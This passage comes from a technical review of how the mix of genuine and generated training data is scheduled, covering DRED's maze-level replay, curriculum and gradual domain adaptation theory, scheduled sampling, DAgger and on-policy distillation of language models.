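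ACCEL-D's agents also never trained for long on genuine mazes afterwards, so the results could reflect either lasting damage or the ordinary effect of continuing to train on the wrong levels.

### Features left over from earlier data

Early data can do lasting damage even when a network later fits its new training data well. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained image classifiers for 2,500 epochs and altered the data only during the first 1,000. Some networks started with wrong labels, which the experimenters gradually corrected. Others started with a small fraction of the images and received more after each epoch. For the last 1,500 epochs, every network had the full, correct dataset.

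All the networks ended with an error of about 0.2% on the training images. On test images, the error was 14.8% when the data never changed. It was 16.8% when the experimenters redrew the wrong labels every epoch, 19.2% when they kept each wrong label the same until they corrected it, and 23.4% when they started with a small dataset.

Igl and colleagues suggest that a network tends to reuse features it has already learned if they are good enough, instead of learning better ones. They tested this by training networks on altered data for 700 epochs and then on correct data for another 800. Final accuracy dropped markedly when the early features supported about 60% accuracy on the correct task, but hardly changed when they supported only about 30%. The network apparently replaced nearly useless features but kept mediocre ones. A general loss of flexibility would not explain this pattern, because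 it would also have harmed the networks with the least useful early features.

If generated levels have the same effect, a generator that is roughly right could do more lasting damage than one that produces nonsense, but this has not been tested.

Igl and colleagues also developed a remedy for reinforcement learning. It periodically trains a fresh network to copy the current agent's outputs, then continues training with the fresh network. This improved PPO's average test performance on six Procgen games. In the game Climber, the test score rose but the training score did not, which fits the idea that the old network's features generalised badly. However, the 500 training levels came from the same distribution as the test levels, so the experiment did not involve out-of-context levels. The data changed because the agent improved.

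The result for small datasets is a reason to question DRED's schedule. Starting with a fraction of the correct images was worse than starting with all the images and wrong labels. Pawlak similarly found that starting on 2% of the images reduced accuracy more than starting on heavily corrupted ones, although restoring the learning rate removed that loss. DRED starts with 512 genuine mazes and gradually adds variety, which resembles starting small. It still had the highest held-out return in the maze comparison, so any harm from starting small was less than the overall benefit. But a schedule that included some generated mazes from the first update might do better.

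### Scores from an untrained agent

An agent's early weakness could also affect which generated levels enter the buffer. DRED ranks mazes by value loss, which is the error in the network's predicted return. Suppose an untrained network predicts a return near zero everywhere. A maze then scores near zero if the agent wanders without reaching the goal, because the prediction was correct, but scores high if the agent stumbles on the goal and earns 0.8. The top-ranked mazes are therefore those where the agent reached the goal by chance, which has little to do with whether moss points to the goal.

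The rule that the agent must have solved a maze at least once reinforces this bias. Each replay updates a maze's score, so early mistakes can be corrected. However, DRED applies the staleness term, which brings back levels the agent has not played recently, only to genuine mazes. A generated maze with a misleadingly low score may therefore go unplayed for a long time.

It is unclear whether this makes early training worse than late training. Early scores could be close to random. Once the agent has learned to follow moss, its value loss may be highest in mazes that reverse the rule, so later scores could systematically favour the wrong mazes. Garcin and colleagues do not test how useful the scores are at different stages. An experiment could do so by admitting solvable generated mazes at random during the first part of training and comparing the result with selection by score throughout.

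Obando-Ceron and colleagues examined replay scores on generated levels by training PPO agents in Kinetix, a simulator that generates physics puzzles. They compared the scores with a measure of learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's probability of solving the level. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. In the most complex puzzles, replay scores stayed high even though the agent solved few levels and learnability was low. A high score was therefore not a reliable sign that the agent could learn from a level.

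But this problem persisted as the agent gained experience. In the complex puzzles, the network got worse during training at predicting which situations would lead to higher returns. Its weights also grew, and its internal representations of different situations became more alike.

### Training stability under adaptive curricula

Obando-Ceron and colleagues then tried to prevent this decline. They limited the size of the weights in the network that predicts returns, and had it predict probabilities for a set of value ranges instead of a single number. The combination improved performance under Prioritised Level Replay, ACCEL and a curriculum that selects levels by learnability.

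The benefit of stabilisation grew with longer training. On the simplest puzzles, extending training from two to five billion steps lowered the ordinary agent's return, while the stabilised agent kept improving. In another test, training moved from small puzzles to medium ones and back. The stabilised agent kept more of its improvement on held-out medium puzzles.

This is the closest evidence on plasticity from generated levels, but it does not show that the effect is specific to early training. The symptoms worsened over long training, and the experiments did not compare early shifts with late ones. Stabilisation also helped under domain randomisation, which samples levels from a fixed distribution, so changes in the curriculum cannot be the only cause.

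In *This Dataset Does Not Exist*, Besnier, Jain and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers entirely on generated images. Training was unstable when they continually changed the images, particularly in the first epochs, though they give no measurement of this. They suspect that the images' statistics varied too much between batches. Replacing only half of the images each epoch gave 78.6% accuracy on real photographs, compared with 70.6% for a fixed set. The classifiers saw no real images during training, so the instability came from changes in the generated data, not from switching between real and generated data.

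Forgetting would cause more harm late in training than early. *Momentum Adversarial Distillation* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2022) studies a small network that learns to imitate a larger one using only generated images. The generator keeps changing to produce images on which the two networks disagree. Large changes can make the small network forget what it learned earlier, so the method also trains it on images from a slowly changing average of the generator's past versions.

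If a maze-solving agent forgets in the same way, out-of-context levels would do the most harm just before training ends, because the agent would have no time left to recover. That is also when DRED's schedule gives generated levels the most weight.

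## How does a gradual mixing schedule work?

DRED draws every training level from one distribution over its buffer, and the mixing coefficient changes that distribution during training. At the start, the agent plays only genuine levels. By the end, scores determine the mix of genuine and generated levels, apart from a guaranteed minimum of genuine ones.

### DRED's sampling rule

In the replay phase, when the agent learns, Garcin and colleagues sample levels from

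$$P_\Lambda = (1-\rho)\big[(1-\eta)\,P_S + \eta\,P_{S'}\big] + \rho\,P_R$$

Here $\eta$ is the mixing coefficient. $P_S$ and $P_{S'}$ both give more probability to levels with a high value loss, but $P_S$ covers only the genuine levels, while $P_{S'}$ covers the whole buffer, including the generated levels. $P_R$ is the staleness term from Prioritised Level Replay and covers only genuine levels. Its weight $\rho$ is 0.3 in the maze experiment.

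When $\eta$ is 0, the rule is the same as Prioritised Level Replay on the 512 genuine mazes. $\eta$ then rises linearly to 1 at the end of training. The weight of $P_R$ does not change, so at least 30% of plays always go to genuine mazes, however highly the generated ones score.

Raising $\eta$ also spreads the agent's practice over more levels. In $P_S$, a level's weight is proportional to $(1/\text{rank})^{10}$, so the top-ranked maze gets 99.9% of the total. In $P_{S'}$, the weight is proportional to $1/\text{rank}$, so the top maze in a buffer of 1,000 would get about 13%. Sampling would therefore become more varied even if the generator produced nothing. This is unlikely to explain DRED's lead, because uniform sampling spreads practice evenly over the genuine mazes and still performed much worse than DRED on held-out ones.

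### The share of generated levels

If $w$ is the fraction of $P_{S'}$ that falls on generated levels, the agent plays generated levels with probability

$$s = (1-\rho)\,\eta\,w$$

In a hypothetical run where $\rho$ is 0.1 and $P_{S'}$ puts 80% of its weight on generated levels, the generated share is 0 at the start, $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.36$ halfway through, and 0.72 at the end. With $\rho$ at 0.3, the value from the maze experiment, the shares would be 0, 0.28 and 0.56.

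In practice $w$ changes too, because generated levels enter the buffer only as training proceeds. The buffer starts with only genuine mazes, so $w$ is zero. A weak agent then solves too few generated mazes to add many. If $w$ rose evenly from 0 to 0.8 over the hypothetical run, the generated share halfway through would be 0.18 instead of 0.36. If the buffer filled within the first few updates, the change in $w$ would make almost no difference.

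Gradually filling the buffer is not enough by itself. ACCEL-D also started with a buffer of genuine mazes, but it kept $\eta$ at 1 and still did badly on held-out mazes.

### Why the schedule only delays the shift

Let $r$ be the distribution of the genuine levels the agent plays and $g$ the distribution of the generated ones. The agent trains on the mixture $m = (1-s)\,r + s\,g$. For any event $A$, such as the goal lying on the mossy side of a fork,

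$$m(A) - r(A) = s\,\big[g(A) - r(A)\big]$$

Taking the largest difference over all events gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(m, r) = s \cdot \mathrm{TV}(g, r)$$

The mixture's distance from the genuine levels is the generator's distance multiplied by the generated share.

Suppose the goal is on the mossy side of a fork in 80% of the genuine mazes but only 40% of the generated ones. On this one feature the generator is 0.4 away from the genuine mazes. The hypothetical run then looks like this:

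| Mixing coefficient | Generated share | Distance from genuine mazes | Goal on the mossy side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.144 | 65.6% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.288 | 51.2% |

By the end, following moss is barely better than avoiding it. If $P_{S'}$ put 90% of its weight on generated mazes instead of 80%, the last figure would be 47.6%, and the best policy in training would be to avoid moss.

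The schedule does not make the generated mazes more accurate. It ends with the same mixing rule as a run with $\eta$ at 1 throughout, and the generated share is largest at the end. An agent that trained for long enough on the final mixture, and retained no effects of earlier training, would end up with the same policy under any schedule. A gradual rise can therefore help only if the earlier mixtures affect the final policy. They could do so because early errors cause lasting damage, because a stronger agent selects better mazes for the buffer, or because training stops before the agent has fully adapted to the final mixture. The staleness term is the more dependable protection, since it limits how large the generated share can become.

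The total shift doesn't have to peak at the end, even though the share of generated data does. In the maze experiment, the shift appeared early and then stayed fairly stable. This is likely because DRED starts as Prioritised Level Replay, which already has a large skew. As $\eta$ rises, the skew from replaying a few top-ranked mazes shrinks while the generator's errors contribute more.

The formula also measures distance from the genuine mazes in hand, not from the target. Those mazes are close to the target on a common feature such as the moss rule, but far from it on whole layouts. Mixing in good generated mazes can therefore bring the training data closer to the target.

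### Fixed and adaptive ratios

The simplest alternative is a constant ratio, which keeps the generated share, and so the generator's contribution to the shift, the same throughout training. Model-based policy optimisation, a method for training simulated robots, trains on both real steps and steps predicted by a learned model. *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the method's designers fixed the real share of the training data at 5%. Such a low share works partly because each predicted sequence is short and starts from a state the robot actually reached, so the model's errors have little time to build up.

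Li and colleagues also use a fixed ratio. Their teacher agent learns which levels to create for a student. Each real record of the student's progress requires a full round of student training, so they add records from a diffusion model and set the ratio of real data at 0.25. In tests with a lunar lander, a walking robot and mazes, students did better with this teacher than with one trained without the generated records. The ratio applies to the teacher's records, not the student's levels, and the comparison does not show that a constant ratio is better than a changing one.

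Another option is to replace only some of the generated data at a time. Besnier and colleagues trained a classifier on 13,000 generated images at a time and replaced half of them after every epoch, so an image stayed for two epochs on average. After 1,500 epochs and an adjustment to the network's normalisation using unlabelled photographs, the classifier reached 88.8% accuracy on real photographs, compared with 88.4% for a classifier trained on real photographs for 150 epochs. The test set had only 500 photographs, so the difference is two photographs.

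Partial replacement slows the change from one epoch to the next, but it does not make the data more realistic. The method would need a separate limit on the share of generated data in a mixed buffer.

A schedule can also adjust the ratio according to how well training is going. Lai and colleagues trained a second agent, the controller, to adjust the settings of model-based policy optimisation during a run. The controller observes the number of real steps so far, the model's prediction error, the policy's current return and a few other measurements. It can multiply or divide the share of real data by a constant, and its reward is the policy's average return in the true environment. The controlled runs clearly outperformed the original settings on all six simulated robot tasks. The controller changed several settings, but adjusting the share of real data alone kept much of the benefit on almost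 all the tasks.

This approach takes a lot of compute, because each episode of the controller's training is an entire training run of the robot. DRED could use a simpler rule that raises $\eta$ only while the return on a reserved set of genuine mazes holds steady. The reserved mazes would no longer be available for training, which is a significant loss when there are only 512.

### Curricula that move towards a known target

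Another family of methods changes the training distribution gradually but ends at the target. Self-paced reinforcement learning chooses the training distribution $q_t$ at stage $t$ by solving

$$\min_{q_t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_t}[V(\pi, x)] \ge \delta, \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}) \le \epsilon$$

In each stage, the training distribution moves as close to the target $p$ as possible while the agent's average return stays at or above $\delta$. This return requirement limits how far the distribution can move. The target appears in the objective, so the designer must know it or have samples that represent it.

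*On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2023) identifies two faults in this scheme. First, a curriculum can meet the condition on average return with a bad mix of tasks. If $\delta$ is 0.5, it can contain only levels the agent always solves and levels it never solves, with none of intermediate difficulty. Second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't account for how similar two levels are, so the distribution may jump between very different levels.

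Optimal transport takes similarity into account. It treats probability as material that has to be moved from one distribution to another, and the cost depends on how far each piece travels. The 2-Wasserstein distance is

$$W_2(q, p) = \Big(\min_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim \phi}\big[d(x, y)^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}$$

where $\phi$ is a plan that pairs levels from $q$ with levels from $p$, and $d(x,y)$ is the distance between two levels. Suppose an agent can learn to reach a goal from one tile away, and the target task starts nine tiles away. A halfway mixture starts half the episodes at one tile and half at nine. The halfway point under optimal transport starts every episode at five.

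*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared these approaches in a maze with a fixed layout and a varying start. Agents that trained only on the distant target starts learned nothing, because they never reached the goal. A weighted mixture of easy and target starts did worse than starts picked at random from the whole maze. The transport curriculum, called GRADIENT, learned fastest. It moves to the next stage when the agent's return passes a threshold, so performance determines when each stage begins but not which starts it contains.

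Klink and colleagues' own method, CURROT, also lets performance change the route. It minimises the Wasserstein distance to the target but requires every level in the curriculum to meet the return threshold, so an easy level cannot make up for an impossible one. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on CURROT and describes a threshold that falls over time, which lets harder levels in. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Köprülü and colleagues have since extended the approach to choose tasks that balance learning progress against safety limits.

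These methods depend on a good measure of distance between levels. Klink and colleagues tested CURROT and GRADIENT in a maze with a long wall, where the curriculum moved the goal. When they measured distance along the shortest walkable path, the final returns on the target were 0.62 and 0.60. When they used straight-line distance in a space that also encoded the height of the walls, the returns were 0 and 0.01.

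A designer with 512 genuine mazes could use them to represent the target, since both methods work with samples, usually a few hundred. But the curriculum would end on those mazes, and the agent could memorise them. The designer would also need a distance measure that places two mazes far apart when moss means opposite things in them, even if only a few tiles differ. Huang and colleagues tested only discrete or low-dimensional tasks, and mazes with 225 tiles are harder to compare.

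### What gradual domain adaptation proves

Theoretical work on classification supports the idea that small steps are easier than one large step. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, start with a classifier trained on labelled source data and a series of unlabelled datasets that change gradually towards the target. At each step, they use the current classifier to label the next dataset, then train a new classifier on those labels.

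Their theorem assumes that no example moves further than $\Delta$ between one dataset and the next, and that $\Delta$ is smaller than the margin $M$, the distance the classifier tries to keep between the examples and its decision boundary. With high probability,

$$\text{new loss} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\Delta/M} \times \text{old loss} \;+\; \alpha^* \;+\; \text{sampling error}$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could achieve on the new data. If each shift is half the margin, the old loss may grow fourfold in one step. Even with tiny shifts it may double, which allows a thousandfold increase over ten steps. Kumar and colleagues show that exponential growth can really occur, so the guarantee is useful only when the first classifier is very accurate. Adapting directly to the target can do worse still, because the classifier may get every target example wrong.

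In experiments, gradual adaptation did much better than this worst case. A classifier trained on upright handwritten digits recognised 31.9% of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Retraining it on its own labels for those digits raised its accuracy only to 33.0%, but retraining it the same way on gradually increasing rotations raised its accuracy to 87.9%.

Kumar and colleagues then replaced the gradual rotations with a gradual mixture, which has the same form as DRED's schedule. Over 20 steps, the share of fully rotated digits rose from 5% to 100%, while the rest stayed nearly upright. Accuracy on the target was 33.5%, almost the same as with no intermediate steps. Each step changed the distribution by only 0.05 in total variation, but every digit that changed turned by about 55 degrees. The classifier therefore never trained on half-rotated digits, which could have helped it adapt to the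 fully rotated ones.

Later work supports the emphasis on distance. The error bound in *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) adds up the shifts instead of multiplying them, so it grows with the length of the path from source to target. Optimal transport gives the shortest path. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* (2022) likewise concludes that the method is unsuitable when neighbouring datasets are far apart.

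The theory's assumptions do not fit DRED well. The theory deals with missing labels, whereas DRED's simulator supplies the correct reward in every maze. It also assumes that some classifier does well on each intermediate dataset, but if half the mazes in a mixture reverse the moss rule and the agent can't tell which ones, no policy can do well on both kinds. Finally, the theory describes a path that ends at the target, while DRED starts with genuine mazes and moves away from them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect DRED's schedule to work, although the failed mixture experiment does not prove that it fails.

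Huang and colleagues prove a related result for reinforcement learning. When a curriculum moves to its next stage, the performance of the previous stage's best policy drops by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two stages. Their proof requires rewards and the effects of actions to be the same in every level, with only the agent's starting point varying, so it doesn't apply to mazes with different walls and goals.

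### Genuine data first or last?

Most of these methods put the target last, and there is a good argument for putting genuine data last too. Robot designers often train a policy in simulation, where practice is easier, and then tune it on the real machine. Because the final updates come from the real task, they can correct what the policy learned from the simulator's errors.

Lai and colleagues give a mathematical version of the argument. Let $b$ be the real share of the training data and $N$ the number of real steps collected so far. Their bound on the lost return has one term for having too little data, which grows with $b/N$, and one for the model's errors, which shrinks as $b/N$ grows. Some value of $b/N$ balances the two, so $b$ should rise as the agent collects more real steps. For example, if a 5% real share is best with 5,000 real steps, a 50% share would be best with 50,000.

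The learned controller arrived at the same pattern, raising the real share in all six tasks. Lai and colleagues note that an earlier method by Kalweit and Boedecker tied the share to the agent's uncertainty and also used more predicted data at first and more real data later. *M3* (2024), a method for designing electronic circuits, also raises the real share as training proceeds. The bound rests on simplifying assumptions, including that each action has only one possible outcome.

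In all these cases the stock of real data grows during training, but DRED's stays at 512 mazes, and its generator does not improve after the agent starts to learn. If the same reasoning carried over to levels, it would favour a constant mix of real and generated levels. This is only an analogy, because the agent can collect any number of steps within each real maze.

Finishing on genuine data is also riskier when the stock is fixed, because a long final period on the same 512 mazes would probably bring memorisation back. Lai and colleagues saw a similar problem with scarce real data. On some of the harder robot tasks, an agent that made 20 updates per real step did worse than one that made a single update.

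Starting with genuine levels makes most sense when there are few of them, the agent can already learn from them, and the generator is accurate enough that its variety outweighs its errors. The moss-and-lava mazes appear to meet these conditions. Finishing with genuine data makes more sense when it is plentiful or still arriving, when the generator has a consistent fault that later practice can correct, or when the target task is so hard that an untrained agent would never earn a reward, as in Huang and colleagues' maze.

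A designer could also combine the two orders by raising the generated share for most of the run, then finishing with a short period on genuine levels and stopping when the return on a held-out set begins to fall. Garcin and colleagues did not test such a schedule, so it is unclear whether 512 mazes are enough to correct the generator's errors before the agent starts to memorise the mazes.

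## Do gradual schedules work in other kinds of training?

Gradual schedules have been used for longer in models that produce a sequence one step at a time, such as language models and driving controllers. These models often train on correct histories but must later continue from their own, including their mistakes. Gradually replacing correct histories with the model's own during training has improved results on several tasks. But few of the experiments compare a schedule with a constant mix that has the same overall proportion of the model's own histories. DRED's linear schedule also lacks a comparison with an equivalent constant mix.

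### Scheduled sampling

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it takes the tokens so far, called the prefix, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The standard training method, teacher forcing, always uses prefixes from real text. When the model is in use, it chooses the tokens in the prefix itself. This is covariate shift with prefixes as the inputs, and it compounds because one bad token produces an unfamiliar prefix, which makes another bad token more likely.

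Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed flipping a weighted coin for every token during training. With probability $\epsilon$ the algorithm supplies the true previous token, and otherwise it supplies one sampled from the model. In both cases the model must predict the next token of the real text, so this differs from retraining a generator on its own output. The probability $\epsilon$ starts at or near 1 and falls with the number of training batches, $i$, in one of three ways:

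- Linear decay, $\epsilon_i = \max(\epsilon_{\min},\, k - ci)$, falls at a constant rate to a chosen minimum.
- Exponential decay, $\epsilon_i = k^i$ with $k < 1$, falls fastest at the start.
- Inverse sigmoid decay, $\epsilon_i = k/(k + e^{i/k})$ with $k \ge 1$, stays high at first and then drops. With $k = 1{,}000$, it reaches one half after about 6,900 batches.

Training starts with true tokens because an untrained model's samples are close to random, so learning from them would be very slow. Gkioxari, Toshev and Jaitly (2016) give the same reason for using the method in a network that locates the joints of a human body one after another. They report that the method improved their results.

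Bengio and colleagues first tested the method on writing captions for photographs. Both scores in the table measure overlap with captions written by people.

| Previous tokens supplied in training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| True at first, then increasingly the model's own | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| True at first, then increasingly random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Always the model's own | 11.2 | 49.7 |

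The model that trained only on its own tokens never learned the task properly, so a gradual start helped here. But the experiment did not test a constant share of the model's own tokens, such as half, which might have worked as well as the schedule. Random words also produced part of the gain, which suggests that practice with damaged prefixes of any kind is useful.

When Bengio and colleagues chose randomly between real and model-generated tokens once per caption instead of once per token, results were about as poor as when they fed the model only its own tokens. They suspect that consecutive errors amplified each other early in training.

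A speech recognition experiment varied the schedule. The model labelled each short frame of a recording, and the share of true previous labels it was given fell linearly over ten epochs before levelling off.

| True labels at the start | True labels at the end | Frame error rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 46.0% |
| 90% | 50% | 42.0% |
| 50% | 0% | 35.0% |
| 25% | 0% | 34.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 35.8% |

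Here the kind of labels the model received at the end of training mattered much more than the schedule for introducing them. The three versions that ended on the model's own labels finished within 1.3 points of each other, including the one with no schedule. Bengio and colleagues explain that neighbouring frames usually share a label, so a model that always receives the true previous label relies on it too much and makes too little use of the sound. A model that receives only its own labels learns to ignore them and use the sound instead.

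Some later systems stopped the schedule partway. Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017) did this for Google's voice search in *State-of-the-Art Speech Recognition with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They raised the share of the model's own tokens linearly to 0.4 and then held it there. The word error rate fell from 7.7% to 7.1%.

### Huszár's proof

Scheduled sampling has a flaw that no schedule removes. Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, proved that its objective can prefer a wrong distribution to the right one, even with unlimited data. His proof uses sequences of two symbols, $x_1$ and $x_2$. If $P$ is the true distribution and $Q$ the model's, scheduled sampling minimises

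$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{x_1} \| Q_{x_1}) + \epsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_{x_1}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{x_2 \mid x_1 = z} \| Q_{x_2 \mid x_1 = z}) + (1-\epsilon)\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q_{x_1}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{x_2} \| Q_{x_2 \mid x_1 = z})$$

The first two terms are smallest when $Q$ equals $P$. The third applies when the model's own sample $z$ has replaced the first symbol. The target is still the second symbol of the original sequence, which is independent of $z$. This term is therefore smallest when the model ignores the first symbol and predicts the overall frequency of each second symbol.

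Suppose the training text consists of "New York" and "Los Angeles" in equal numbers. When the model's sample replaces "Los" with "New" in a "Los Angeles" example, the model has to predict "Angeles" after "New". If the coin always chooses the model's sample, "York" and "Angeles" each follow "New" half the time, so the model does best on this objective by producing all four combinations equally often. For other values of $\epsilon$, the model learns to write "York" after "New" with probability $(1+\epsilon)/2$. At the voice search system's final $\epsilon$ of 0.6, that probability would be 80%.

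The objective is therefore worst at the end of a schedule that falls to zero. Huszár suspects that scheduled sampling did well on captions because training stopped before the model converged. If so, this schedule, like DRED's, can help only while its earlier mixtures still affect the result.

The bias matters less when the input determines the output. In the example, a photograph of New York would make "New" the likely sample and "York" the right continuation. This may be why the method also worked for parsing, where most sentences have only one correct grammatical structure. The method raised the parsing score from 86.5 to 88.1.

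### Scheduled sampling in large language models

Scheduled sampling did not become a standard method for large language models, mainly because it makes training slow. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the algorithm is inherently sequential, since the model must generate each token before it can process the next. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (Cen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds that switching between generation and training at every step is very inefficient for a model spread over many processors.

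They instead prepare the mixed texts in batches between rounds of training. After an initial period with true tokens only, they keep the share of the model's own tokens at 0.2, citing Huszár's result. They also continue to train on the unmodified text. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 60.2%, although this model had trained for one epoch more than the baseline.

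The benefit did not always last. On general questions, a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's in 9.1% of cases, compared with 8.0% for an ordinarily fine-tuned model. After both models had also trained on preference data, the figures were 13.9% and 14.1%.

Cen and colleagues also tried changing the targets. The model writes its own answer, and then the same model, given the reference answer, supplies a corrected next token at each position. Each target now follows from the prefix the model produced, which avoids the mismatch in Huszár's proof. This version scored 10.4% on general questions, and 15.9% after preference training. On the mathematics problems it did slightly worse than the mixed texts.

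### DAgger and the expert's share of control

Imitation learning has the same problem with histories. A learner copies an expert, such as a human driver, from recorded examples. If it makes mistakes in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the expert encountered, it can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own driving. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, that bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step. The learner would make only one mistake on average if its error rate stayed at 1% in the situations it reaches itself.

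Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm that trains the learner on those situations. It is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Iteration $i$ has three steps:

1. The expert and the learner share control. At each moment the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$, and the learner acts otherwise.
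2. The expert gives the correct action for every state they visit, whoever was in control.
3. The algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new learner on the whole collection.

The second step avoids Huszár's problem because the expert's answer applies to the state the learner has reached, whereas in scheduled sampling the target still comes from the original sequence.

The expert's share, $\beta_i$, usually starts at 1, and the theory requires only that its average over all iterations approaches zero. Even a small share can change the states that the algorithm collects. With a 1% share, the expert has a 78% chance of acting at least once in a 150-step episode. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the states visited under shared control differ from the learner's own by a total variation distance of at most $T\beta_i$, so this bound is useful only when $\beta_i$ is below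 $1/T$.

After $N$ iterations, the expert's involvement adds at most the following to the bound on the best learner's loss:

$$\frac{2\,\ell_{\max}}{N}\Big[n_\beta + T\sum_{i > n_\beta} \beta_i\Big]$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss and $n_\beta$ is the number of iterations in which $\beta_i$ exceeds $1/T$. With 150 steps and 20 iterations, the penalty is 0.1 times the maximum loss if the expert hands over completely after the first iteration. If the expert's share halves each time, the penalty is about 0.9 times the maximum. If it falls by only a tenth each time, the penalty is twice the maximum, so the guarantee is empty. The theory therefore favours a fast handover.

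Experiments broadly agree. Ross and colleagues trained a controller for a kart-racing game by handing control from the expert to the learner immediately, and after 15 iterations it never fell off the track. A controller trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because those laps contained few mistakes to recover from.

In Super Mario Bros., halving the expert's share of the moves each iteration gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the learner took over immediately. This difference is small, as stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Ross and colleagues suggest that early learners without the expert got stuck against obstacles and kept collecting data from the same situation, while an occasional expert move freed them and made the data more varied. When the expert's share fell by only a tenth each iteration, learning was much slower and had not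 finished after 20 iterations.

### How a weak student misleads its teacher

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. At each position in a text, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The text comes from a fixed dataset in supervised distillation, while the student writes it in on-policy distillation. On-policy training therefore uses prefixes that match those the student continues in use.

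But the teacher's judgements are reliable only for text similar to what it was trained on. *Speculative Knowledge Distillation* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a weak student, translating from Assamese into English, repeated the phrase "in the past" dozens of times. A teacher's next-word probabilities for such a text provide little information about how to translate.

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) measured how often the next action was appropriate after a student agent had made an error and not corrected it, in tasks that involved using tools and acting in text-based environments. The action was appropriate in 80.2% of cases when the teacher wrote all of it, but in only 56.2% when the teacher had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command.

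This problem is severe at the start of training and may persist as training continues. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, tracked the teacher's perplexity on the student's text, which is higher when the teacher assigns that text a lower probability. Perplexity rose with each turn of an episode and fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200.

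Their remedy is close to DAgger's. The teacher takes each turn with a probability that falls from 1 to 0 over the first 80% of training, and the student takes the remaining turns. Success rates were on average 25.5% higher, in relative terms, than with plain on-policy distillation, and the smallest student gained most. That comparison shows that the teacher's turns help, but not whether reducing them gradually adds to the benefit. *SG-OPD* (2026) uses a similar schedule for whole solutions. Early in training, it adds teacher solutions that have passed a correctness check, then phases them out.

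### Speculative knowledge distillation

Xu and colleagues' method mixes student and teacher tokens without a preset schedule. The student generates five tokens at a time, and the algorithm checks whether each is among the teacher's 25 most probable tokens at that position. It discards the first token that fails and any after it, samples one replacement token from the teacher, and has the student continue from there.

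The mix of teacher and student tokens then shifts by itself as the student improves. At first, many of the untrained student's tokens are rejected, so the text comes largely from the teacher. As more of the student's tokens are accepted, training becomes more like on-policy distillation.

The table shows results for a student with 2 billion parameters and a teacher with 7 billion, trained on about 1,000 prompts per task.

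| Source of the training text | Translation (COMET score) | School mathematics (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 73.3 | 22.5 |
| Student only | 36.1 | 25.3 |
| Dataset or student, with equal probability | 74.8 | 26.2 |
| Student, with rejected tokens replaced | 75.3 | 29.1 |

Training only on student text gave a low translation score because the student started out weak. When Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on reference translations, on-policy distillation scored 74.6. An abrupt switch was a poor substitute for a gradual one. Students that trained on the fixed dataset for the first half and on their own text for the second often did worse than students that used either one throughout.

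The equal mix is the closest to a constant schedule here, and the adaptive method beat it on both tasks. But the equal mix chooses the source once for a whole text, while the adaptive method chooses it for each token. The two methods therefore differ in both the timing and the unit of mixing, and the caption experiments showed that the unit can matter a lot.

*CA-OPD* (2026) adds an explicit schedule to token replacement. For the first tenth of training, the student's token must have a teacher probability of at least 0.50. The threshold then falls gradually to 0.25.

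### A constant mix of 0.1

A constant mix can also work very well. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpolated Policy Distillation*, draw every token from

$$m_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\text{student}} + \gamma\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}$$

with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.1. To avoid consulting the teacher separately for each token, the student proposes a block and the teacher evaluates it in one pass. If $p$ and $q$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for a proposed token, the algorithm accepts it with probability

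$$\min\big\{1,\; 1 - \gamma + \gamma\, q/p\big\}$$

A token with $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$ would pass 93% of the time. After a rejection, the algorithm draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the teacher than under the student, in proportion to the difference. Shi and colleagues prove that the resulting text follows $m_\gamma$ exactly.

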